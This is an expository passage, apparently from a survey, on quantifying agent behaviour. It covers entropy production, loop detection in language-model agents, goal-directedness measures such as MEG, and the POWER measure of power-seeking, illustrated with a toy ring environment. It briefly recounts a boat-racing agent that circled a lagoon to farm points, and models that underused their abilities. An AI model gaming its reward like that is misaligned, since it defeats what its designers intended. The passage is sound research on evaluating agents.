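| Agent | Occupancy entropy (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per step) | Net flow between neighbours | Entropy production (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | 3 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Patroller | 3 | 0 | 0.125 | infinite |
| Noisy patroller | 3 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 2.54 |
| Motionless agent, pooled starts | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
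| Agent shuttling between two cells | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeker, after arrival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patroller's value is infinite because it never makes the reverse moves. Net flow stays finite, so it is easier to report for very regular agents.

Both formulas assume a steady state, in which the occupancy distribution no longer changes. *Entropy Production for Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Igarashi, 2022) compares two definitions of entropy production that agree in a steady state but can differ before it. While the seeker walks to cell 0, its moves are all one-way, so its entropy production is infinite, but the value drops to 0 once it arrives. The patroller keeps looping, and its entropy production stays infinite. To distinguish reaching a goal from cycling, a researcher should therefore measure only the part of the run after the agent has settled.

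More entropy production does not mean better performance. In *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (2020), Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues applied the formula to brain scans and found 20 times as much entropy production during a movement task as at rest. But individuals with higher values tended to make more errors.

### Loops that look the same backwards

An agent that shuttles between two cells makes the two moves equally often, so its entropy production is 0. The same is true of any steady process with only two states, because it cannot leave a state more often than it comes back. Entropy production is also 0 for an agent pacing a corridor of any length, if the state is its position, because every trip past a point requires a return trip.

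A researcher can find such loops using *autocorrelation*, here the share of times that the agent is in the same state $k$ steps later. For the shuttling agent, this share is 1 when $k$ is even and 0 when it is odd. For the patroller, it is 1 at multiples of 8 and 0 otherwise, and for a settled seeker it is always 1. The wanderer's share falls gradually towards 1/8 without peaks. The loop is still detectable with some noise, since the noisy patroller is back in the same cell 44% of the time after eight steps, compared with 1% after six.

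Recurrence times, the gaps between successive visits to a state, contain similar information in their spread. The patroller's gaps are all exactly eight steps, while the wanderer's have a standard deviation of 14 steps. The average gap can't distinguish the two, because it always equals 1 divided by the state's occupancy and is therefore eight steps for both.

### What the state description leaves out

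Suppose a robot carries parcels from cell 0 through cell 1 to cell 2 and returns empty. In a log of its positions alone, there is no net flow, and the robot looks partly random, with an apparent entropy rate of 0.5 bits, because it leaves cell 1 in either direction equally often. If the log also includes whether the robot is loaded, the same behaviour is a one-way cycle of four states with an entropy rate of 0.

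Sometimes the hidden direction shows in the timing. If the loaded robot takes three steps to cross cell 1 and the empty robot takes one, a reversed log would show slow returns instead of slow deliveries. In *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents*, Martínez, Bisker and colleagues (2018) derived an estimate of entropy production that includes this difference in waiting times. They applied it to molecular motors, whose internal chemistry is hidden, and could detect irreversibility even when a motor made no net progress.

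In other cases, longer sequences reveal a cycle that pairs of states miss. A courier might return to the depot between visits to customers A, B and C, always in that order. Each trip out has a matching trip back, so each pair of states is equally common in both directions, but the log contains "A, depot, B" and never "B, depot, A". *Estimating dissipation from single stationary trajectories* (Roldán and Parrondo, 2010) compares forward and backward sequences from a single long run. This comparison can't detect the agent that shuttles between two cells, however long the sequences, because its path is the same in both directions.

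Merging states also hides flow. Grouping the ring's cells into four pairs of neighbours lowers the noisy patroller's entropy production from 2.54 bits to 1.27, and grouping them into two halves lowers it to 0. Lynn and colleagues prove that, apart from the effects of limited data, splitting groups never lowers the estimate.

Adding a variable to the state can instead turn a cycle into a path. If the patroller's state includes the number of steps it has taken, no state recurs and the loop disappears. Every move is then one-way, so the formula gives infinity even for the wanderer. In a single run, each state also has only one recorded successor, so counting transitions would give the wanderer an entropy rate of 0. A language-model agent whose state is the whole text so far has the same problem, because the text only grows. Researchers can see its loops if they define the state as the current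 web page or the contents of the files.

A battery level is a harder case because it affects what the agent can do next. Suppose the patroller starts in cell 0 with enough charge for 80 steps. If it recharges whenever the battery runs out, position and charge together form a cycle of 80 states. If it never recharges, they form a path that ends when the agent stops moving. A log of the first 60 steps would look the same in both cases, and a reader who saw only the positions might conclude that the patrol could go on forever.

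### How much data the estimates need

The counts of forward and backward moves differ by chance even when the true flow is 0. With 200 separately sampled steps from the wanderer, the estimated entropy production averages about 0.12 bits. Lynn and colleagues checked that the flows in their data vanished when they shuffled the order of the observations. Shuffling an agent's log in the same way shows whether an apparent flow depends on order or is an artefact of the processing.

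One-way moves cause a different problem, because the estimate becomes infinite if even one move is never observed in reverse. A common fix is to add one imaginary observation of every move in each direction. With this fix, the estimate for the patroller on the ring is 4.4 bits after 200 steps and 7.9 after 2,000, so it mostly reflects the length of the log. Lynn and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping brain states into eight clusters, the largest number for which they saw every transition at least once in every task.

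### Irreversibility in trained agents

Researchers have mostly used irreversibility in reinforcement learning for other purposes, such as learning which changes an agent cannot undo (the learned arrow of time in the previous section). *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses irreversibility to detect faults such as noisy sensors and stuck motors. It trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the current state from the next one. A change in the gap between the two models' accuracy suggests a fault.

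The method averaged 0.958 across six simulated environments, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was the best average of fifteen detectors. But the reverse model added no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward model scored about as well, detected faults sooner, and is the one Mittag and colleagues recommend. They also found that eight of the fifteen detectors seemed to find faults in fault-free runs, because scores drift as an episode goes on. Anyone comparing irreversibility early and late in a run faces the same risk, and could reduce it by comparing different runs at the same time step.

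Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested detailed balance directly in language models in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*. They repeatedly gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different words in 20,000 attempts. For 140 sets of three words, the researchers could compare the probability of going round the set in one direction with the probability of going round it in the other. The two agreed within the margin of error, so there was no sign of a preferred direction.

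However, the comparison works only if every move occurred in both directions, so it excludes one-way cycles, which would be the clearest violations of detailed balance. Song, Cao and colleagues suggest that detailed balance helps models avoid repetitive cycles, but it only rules out circulation. In the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE", which is compatible with detailed balance.

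### How often language-model agents loop

Measured rates of looping depend on what counts as a loop. Researchers have used at least five rules:

- *Three in a row:* the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments three times running, as in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).
- *Immediate repeat:* it repeats an action in the same state at once, without progress, as in *OdysseyArena* (2026).
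- *Same result:* it repeats any earlier call and gets the same result, the rule used by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*.
- *Revisit:* it returns to any earlier state, the rule used by Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*.
- *Third time:* it takes the same action in the same state for the third time, as in *Stop Going in Circles* (2026).

Applied to the ring, with the resulting cell as the result of each action, the rules first report a loop at these steps:

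| Rule | Patroller | Agent shuttling between two cells | Seeker staying in cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 3 | never | 3 |
| Immediate repeat | never | never | 2 |
| Same result | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Revisit | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Third time | 17 | 5 | 3 |

The three-in-a-row rule flags the patroller while it is still reaching new cells, and misses the shuttling agent. All five rules flag the seeker for staying at its goal. Most benchmarks avoid that error by ending the run when the agent succeeds, but the rules would also flag an agent whose task is to wait.

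The three-in-a-row rule flagged 12.4% of runs for one unnamed model and 28.9% for another. Chen and colleagues used the same-result rule and found loops in 29.0% of runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on a set of tool-use tasks. When the agent had to summarize its history to save space, the rate rose to 57.3%. Across six Qwen and Gemini models working with shortened histories, runs with a loop failed 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for runs without one.

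In the WikiRace game, a model tries to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hardest games and won only 10% of those, but won every game without a revisit. Ziomek and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models nearly always noticed that they had returned to a page, but often kept alternating between neighbouring pages anyway. Revisits and failure are linked partly because a losing game continues for 30 steps, which leaves more chances for a revisit. A revisit can also be sensible, as when a model goes back from a dead end.

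Evidence on whether loops cause failure is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually ended a loop to the action repeated in it. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the same training raised the success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. The smaller model seems to have looped mostly because it couldn't find a way to complete the task.

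Loose definitions can also count harmless repetition as looping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) studies repetition in models' written reasoning and counts a response as looping only if a 30-word sequence (or the equivalent in word pieces) appears at least 20 times. When the researchers required only ten appearances of a ten-word sequence, nearly all the extra cases they checked were false alarms, such as an algebraic expression that the model needed repeatedly.

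### Loops that are the task

Repetition can serve a goal, as when guards patrol, couriers go back and forth, or maintenance work continues indefinitely. The simulated mouse that led a cat around an obstacle was also using a loop as a tactic. The same-result rule does not count a repeated call as looping if it returns something new. But because the rule ignores the time that passes between calls, it would count four looping actions if an agent checked a long-running program five times and saw "still running" each time, even though checking is reasonable.

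Reward loops are harder to classify. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting targets as they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Its designers considered this a failure, even though the agent was pursuing its reward very effectively.

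Three interventions help to show whether a loop is in pursuit of something: blocking it, moving the reward, and changing the start.

On the open ring, the patroller and an inspector that always heads for the cell it has left unvisited longest both step clockwise forever. Even a test of how well a goal predicts behaviour, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, could not distinguish them. They behave differently if a wall is placed between cells 3 and 4. The patroller walks up to the wall and stays in cell 3, while the inspector paces back and forth around the ring from one side of the wall to the other, with an occupancy entropy of 2.95 bits. The inspector's net flow falls to 0, so a researcher who treated flow as the sign of a patrol would wrongly conclude that it had stopped patrolling.

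Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with a blocker that returned the earlier result instead of repeating a call. Qwen3-8B did not adapt. It still proposed an earlier call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), telling small models not to repeat a failed call did not reduce repetition either. When the researchers made exact repeats impossible, the models wrote different calls instead of rewording the old ones. A change of behaviour under a block may therefore show only that the old action was unavailable, and the researcher has to check whether the new action serves the same goal.

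Moving the reward is more informative if the agent can see that it has moved. If the designers of the boat race moved the targets out of the lagoon, an agent that steered by sight would follow them, while one that had memorized a route would keep circling the lagoon. If nothing visible changes, a fixed policy cannot respond to the move, and retraining the agent would test its ability to learn rather than what the existing policy pursues.

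Changing the agent's starting state shows whether it returns to its loop, like the perturbation test in the previous section, but a stuck agent may return as reliably as a guard. For language-model agents, changing the remembered history while keeping the environment the same is more useful. Chen and colleagues took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's runs and removed the record of the latest call from the agent's history. The agent then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when it could see the record. Those repeats came from forgetting, since a call that served a continuing purpose would have been worth repeating in both conditions. However, in a quarter of its runs with summarized histories, the agent repeated a call that it could still see word for word, so forgetting does not explain all of the repetition.

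Observation noise can act as an unplanned version of these tests. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that a language model working on a physical puzzle got into fewer repetitive loops when its observations were less accurate, and that looping was negatively correlated with success (−0.69). Less accurate observations would normally make a purposeful patrol worse, so an improvement suggests that the agent was stuck in the loop.

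An agent can have a goal and still fail all of these tests if it is not capable enough to find another way to reach that goal. Passing the tests does not show that the goal is the intended one. The boat might return to the targets after every intervention, and only the designers' account of what they wanted would distinguish it from a boat that was patrolling the targets as intended.

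## Testing whether a goal explains the behaviour

To test whether a loop has a purpose, a researcher has to guess what goal the agent is pursuing. One way to check the guess is to predict which actions an agent with that goal would take, then measure how much better the prediction matches the agent's actual choices than random guessing does. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

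### How well a goal predicts actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). In their first example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. Someone who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of 1/2, so the logarithm of the probability they gave to the mouse's actual choice averages −0.69 nats. Someone who expects the mouse to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 averages −0.50 nats. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

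A goal alone does not determine the figure of 0.8, because agents with the same goal can differ in competence. MacDermott and colleagues therefore compare the agent with a whole family of *soft-optimal* policies, which choose better actions more often without always choosing the best:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_\beta(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ is a *rationality parameter*. The policy is uniformly random at $\beta = 0$ and approaches the best policy as $\beta$ grows. It avoids the goal when $\beta$ is negative. If cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and no cheese is worth −1, then $\beta = \ln 2$ gives the probability of 0.8.

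For a single decision, $Q_\beta$ is just the expected utility of the action. For a series of decisions it also includes what follows:

$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(s') + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\beta(s',a')}\right]$$

where $u(s')$ is the utility of the next state and the second term is absent at the last decision. In a Markov decision process, a soft-optimal policy is the most random of all policies with the same average utility. It therefore assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does.

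MEG is the improvement over random guessing for the best choice of $\beta$, added up over all decisions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t) - \ln\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Choosing the best $\beta$ also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling the value of the cheese would make a perfectly reliable mouse look more goal-directed, although its behaviour had not changed.

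When the goal is known, the algorithm is short:

1. Pick a value of $\beta$ and compute the soft-optimal policy, working backwards from the last decision.
2. Compare the average utility of the agent with that of the soft-optimal policy.
3. Raise $\beta$ if the agent does better, and lower it if the agent does worse.
4. Repeat until the two match.

This works because the slope of the average log-probability with respect to $\beta$ equals the agent's average utility minus the soft-optimal policy's. The curve also has no separate peaks where the search could get stuck. For a perfect agent, $\beta$ grows without bound, but the score approaches a finite limit.

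When the goal is unknown, a neural network assigns a utility to each state, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with $\beta$ to find the goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour. This search can miss the best goal, so its result is a lower bound. Like the replacement test, both versions require running other policies in the agent's environment.

### The four ring systems

Each system on the ring makes ten decisions from a uniformly random start, and the proposed goal gives 1 point for each step that ends in cell 0. The maximum score is $10\log_2 3 = 15.85$ bits. The seeker averages slightly less, 15.72 bits, because both ways round are equally good from cell 4, so its clockwise step there has a probability of only 1/2 under this goal. This lowers the score by 1 bit in one run out of eight.

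The patroller scores 0 for this goal, and for any other goal that assigns values to single cells:

1. From a uniformly random start, the patroller has the same occupancy distribution as the wanderer, whose policy is uniformly random.
2. Whatever the cells are worth, the two therefore have the same average utility.
3. The slope at $\beta = 0$ is the difference between those averages, which is 0. Since the curve has no other peak, $\beta = 0$ is the best choice.
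4. At $\beta = 0$ the prediction is a random guess, so the improvement over random guessing is 0.

The patroller's score rises to the maximum if the goal can refer to moves between cells instead of single cells, because a goal that gives 1 point for each clockwise move predicts every action the patroller takes.

| System | Goal of being in cell 0 (bits) | Best goal on single cells (bits) | Best goal on moves (bits) |
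|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeker | 15.72 | 15.85 | 15.85 |
| Patroller | 0 | 0 | 15.85 |
| Drain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drain scores 0 throughout because no action affects where the agent goes. Every policy has the same average utility, so the goal gives no reason to expect one action over another. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any goal the agent cannot influence. MEG therefore distinguishes the seeker from the drain, while occupancy entropy and effective empowerment do not.

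The patroller's score of 0 depends on the uniform start. If every run began in cell 0 and lasted three steps, the goal of being in cell 3 would perfectly predict the patroller's behaviour, and the patroller would score the maximum of 4.75 bits.

A high score also does not mean the agent achieves the goal. If cells are worth more the closer they are to cell 0, an agent that walks to cell 4 and stays there scores 15.72 bits, the same as the seeker. This is because a negative $\beta$ predicts its actions as well as a positive $\beta$ predicts the seeker's. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a researcher could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than a random policy.

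The score also does not separate final goals from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent's highest score for any goal about the earlier outcome is at least as high as its highest score for any goal about the later one. An agent directed towards next week's state of the world must therefore also look directed towards tomorrow's. Researchers can look for evidence of a distant goal in the near future, but that evidence leaves it unclear what the agent ultimately wants.

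### Random mistakes and easy goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them. Wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The agent gets 10 points for each step on the goal square, −10 for each step on a cliff square and −1 for each step on any other square.

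In the first experiment they took an agent that acted well and replaced some of its actions with random ones:

| Chance of a random action | Score for the true reward (nats) | Score for the best goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall as the agent becomes more random, as expected. But making just 10% of actions random removed most of the score for the true reward, which is 37.8 nats for an optimal agent. This is probably because a soft-optimal policy rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas these agents were as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent can therefore have the goal and still score low if the model of its mistakes is wrong.

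The second experiment made the goal easier by adding more goal squares, and measured an optimal agent each time:

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward (nats) | Score for the best goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as goal squares were added, though it rose slightly with the fourth. When many policies do well, an agent's success is weaker evidence that it is trying to succeed. The score for the best goal found stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. With one goal square, the goal found by the search scored lower than the true reward, so the search had missed the best available goal.

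### Agent or device

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but an agent can be predictable without having a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation instead. A *device* follows a rule that maps what it senses to an action, while an *agent* acts, with some errors, to achieve a goal. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many specific rules or goals. If both are equally likely at first, the probability that the system is an agent is

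$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions}) = \frac{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{actions}\mid\text{device})}$$

The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle was an agent, its possible goals were the balloons. If it was a device, it followed a rule that depended on its last action and on what was directly in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. Following walls also counted as device behaviour. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. After 100 random steps, the probability that it was a device was 0.92, since neither explanation worked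 well.

The result also depended on whether the goal could change. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation fitted this run better than an agent explanation with a fixed goal, but an agent explanation that allowed occasional changes of goal fitted much better still.

The same calculation works on the ring. Suppose an agent pursues one of the eight cells with an unknown error rate, while a device picks its actions with fixed but unknown probabilities that are the same in every cell. After ten steps from cell 4, the odds are 79 to one that the seeker is an agent and about 2,300 to one that the patroller is a device. If devices can also sense which cell they are in, the seeker's odds fall to 13 to one, because a device can then behave the same way. The result therefore depends on how capable the researcher allows devices to be.

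Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a particular goal. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing a policy at random:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi\mid\text{optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{chosen at random})}$$

The ring allows 6,561 deterministic policies. If each cell has a random reward and the agent is far-sighted, the best policy is always to walk to the most valuable cell and stay there. Only 48 policies, including the seeker's, do this by a route that could be optimal. Their average $G$ is about 137. The patroller has a $G$ of 0, because no fixed set of rewards for the cells makes it worthwhile to keep walking past the most valuable cell.

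In larger environments the ratio is too hard to compute, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. In random environments with only ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. In a harder test with a simulated taxi, they changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the classifier's rating of the policy, but the rating hardly changed. They took this as evidence that the classifier had learned something else, such as how often a policy stays in the same state.

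The approach was also tried on a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. One version received feedback on a single random token of each training text, and another on every token. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell such versions apart, even when the classifier had been trained on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a recognizable trace, but not that it makes a model more goal-directed.

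### Language models with an assigned goal

An agent that tries hard but lacks skill will score low on MEG. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from skill by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

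In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had an error of about 10%. To find out how well the model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the tower it would build if it measured every block that carefully. If random pairs average 15 cm, simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75.

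Other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, and to build those towers despite distractions and actions that sometimes went wrong. The researchers ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

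Low ability did not fully explain the low scores. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter.

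Long conversations can also degrade a model's performance, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so conversation length alone did not explain the shortfall. The method still assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. It also tests only for pursuit of the assigned goal, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how fully current models use their abilities.

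Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% with no inner walls to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this from an agent that steers by the goal rather than by a habit, such as a preference for moving right.

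Some maps also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The assigned goal explained most of the model's behaviour, but a researcher who tested only that goal would have missed its tendency to move towards the key even when the key was useless.

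They also tested whether the model's wrong moves were consistent with its internal representation of the map, by training a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some of these errors may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the map rather than a weak goal. But some wrong moves would be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, and the model's moves overall fit the reconstructed maps less well than the real ones. Altering the internal activity at a single layer also did not reliably change the model's moves, so the experiment does not establish that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

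*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes a related approach that doesn't use prediction scores. It checks whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about its surroundings, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and some goal.

### Whether the observer supplies the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may fit all three. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system.

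Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. To decide whether a system is an agent, an observer must choose where the system ends, which variables could cause its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has that as its goal, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. They also recall the standard result, from work on inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

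Some of these examples are not problems for MEG. A reward of zero is consistent with every policy but predicts only random behaviour, so every policy has a MEG of 0 for it. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, and say that its goal-directedness depends on how we formalize the situation. But if every choice gives the same utility, MEG is 0 however we label the states, as in the drain example.

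A flexible enough goal is a more serious problem. Suppose the goal can give a separate value to every move from every cell of the ring, and let the value of each move be the logarithm of the probability with which the agent makes it. At $\beta = 1$, the soft-optimal policy is then identical to the agent's own policy. The score per decision becomes

$$\log_2 3 - H(A\mid S)$$

which measures only how predictable the agent's actions are. On the ordinary ring, $H(A\mid S)$ is also the effective empowerment, so the score would just be 1.58 bits minus a quantity we already have. Every deterministic policy would get the maximum, including one that someone had filled in by rolling dice.

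MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting goals to outcomes and excluding the agent's own actions. They note, for example, that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. This restriction is why the patroller scores 0, but a guard that really was meant to walk clockwise would also score 0. If the researcher leaves out the outcome an agent is pursuing, the agent's score can be misleadingly low, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence against one.

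Another reply is to penalize complicated goals, as Orseau and colleagues propose. Naming one of eight cells takes 3 bits, while specifying an action for every cell takes 12.7. After ten decisions, subtracting this penalty leaves the seeker with 12.7 of its 15.7 bits, and leaves a policy with randomly chosen actions with only 3.2. But the penalty is subtracted once and the score grows with every decision, so after a thousand decisions the penalty hardly matters. It is better to compare the goal with the shortest rule that predicts the same actions. "Always step clockwise" is equally short as a goal and as a rule, so the patroller's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the goal. The seeker's goal is 9.7 bits shorter than a table of its actions. Even this advantage depends on the description language, because a language with a short phrase for "walk to cell 0" would make the rule short too.

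Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a score for one agent is hard to extend to several. If two mice choose at the same time, the best move for each depends on the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions, which limits what researchers can compute. Their experiment on detecting goals inside networks is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. Separately trained networks can do the same thing with very different weights, so the classifier's failure does not rule out finding a goal in the activity of a single network.

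*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to the view of Abel and colleagues because it makes agency a property of perspective and not of the system. This describes the view accurately but gives no reason to reject it. A measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary, as speed does, since two observers who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the variables, the starts and the allowed goals will compute the same MEG. They may still disagree about which variables to use, and they cannot settle that from the agent's behaviour. In practice the two sides are close, since Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

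The most effective way to narrow the choice of goals is to change the environment, because goals that fit equally well in one environment often predict different behaviour in another. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition by Kenton and colleagues that centres on such changes: agents are systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. Suppose we alter the ring's floor so that the clockwise action moves the agent anticlockwise, and vice versa. If the seeker is only a fixed table of actions, it now moves away from cell 0 unless it starts there. It spends 1/8 of its time in cell 0, no more than a random policy, and its MEG for that goal drops from 15.72 bits to 0. An agent that noticed the change and still wanted to be in cell 0 would swap its actions and keep its score.

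As with moving a reward, the test is informative only if the agent can detect the change. MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where the researcher measured it, and MacDermott and colleagues leave extending it to changed conditions for future work. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design environments freely could in principle identify an agent's goal completely, but only if the agent sees everything, always acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. They consider this unlikely for agents built on language models.

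## Judging whether a score is evidence of power-seeking

A goal can explain an agent's behaviour well whether or not the agent seeks power on the way to it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to measure how useful each position would be for many different goals and check whether the agent moves towards the useful positions because they are useful.

### Value averaged over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They imagine an agent in state $s$ that receives a random reward function $R$ from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and then acts perfectly. Its average success is the state's *POWER*:

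$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each cell of the ring has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In the drain, the agent cannot choose its path, so its POWER is 0.5, the average reward of a cell. On the ordinary ring, an agent that maximizes only its next reward can pick the best of three cells, which gives 0.75 on average. An agent that maximizes its long-run reward can settle in the best of all eight cells, which gives an average of 8/9, or about 0.89.

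Like empowerment, POWER depends on the position and the environment, not on the policy. The wanderer, the seeker and the patroller therefore all have the same POWER. The two measures also rank simple cases the same way, but on different scales:

| Cells in which the agent could settle | Empowerment (bits) | Long-run POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
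| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.999 |

Doubling the number of cells always adds one bit of empowerment but adds less and less POWER, because the best of many random rewards is already close to 1.

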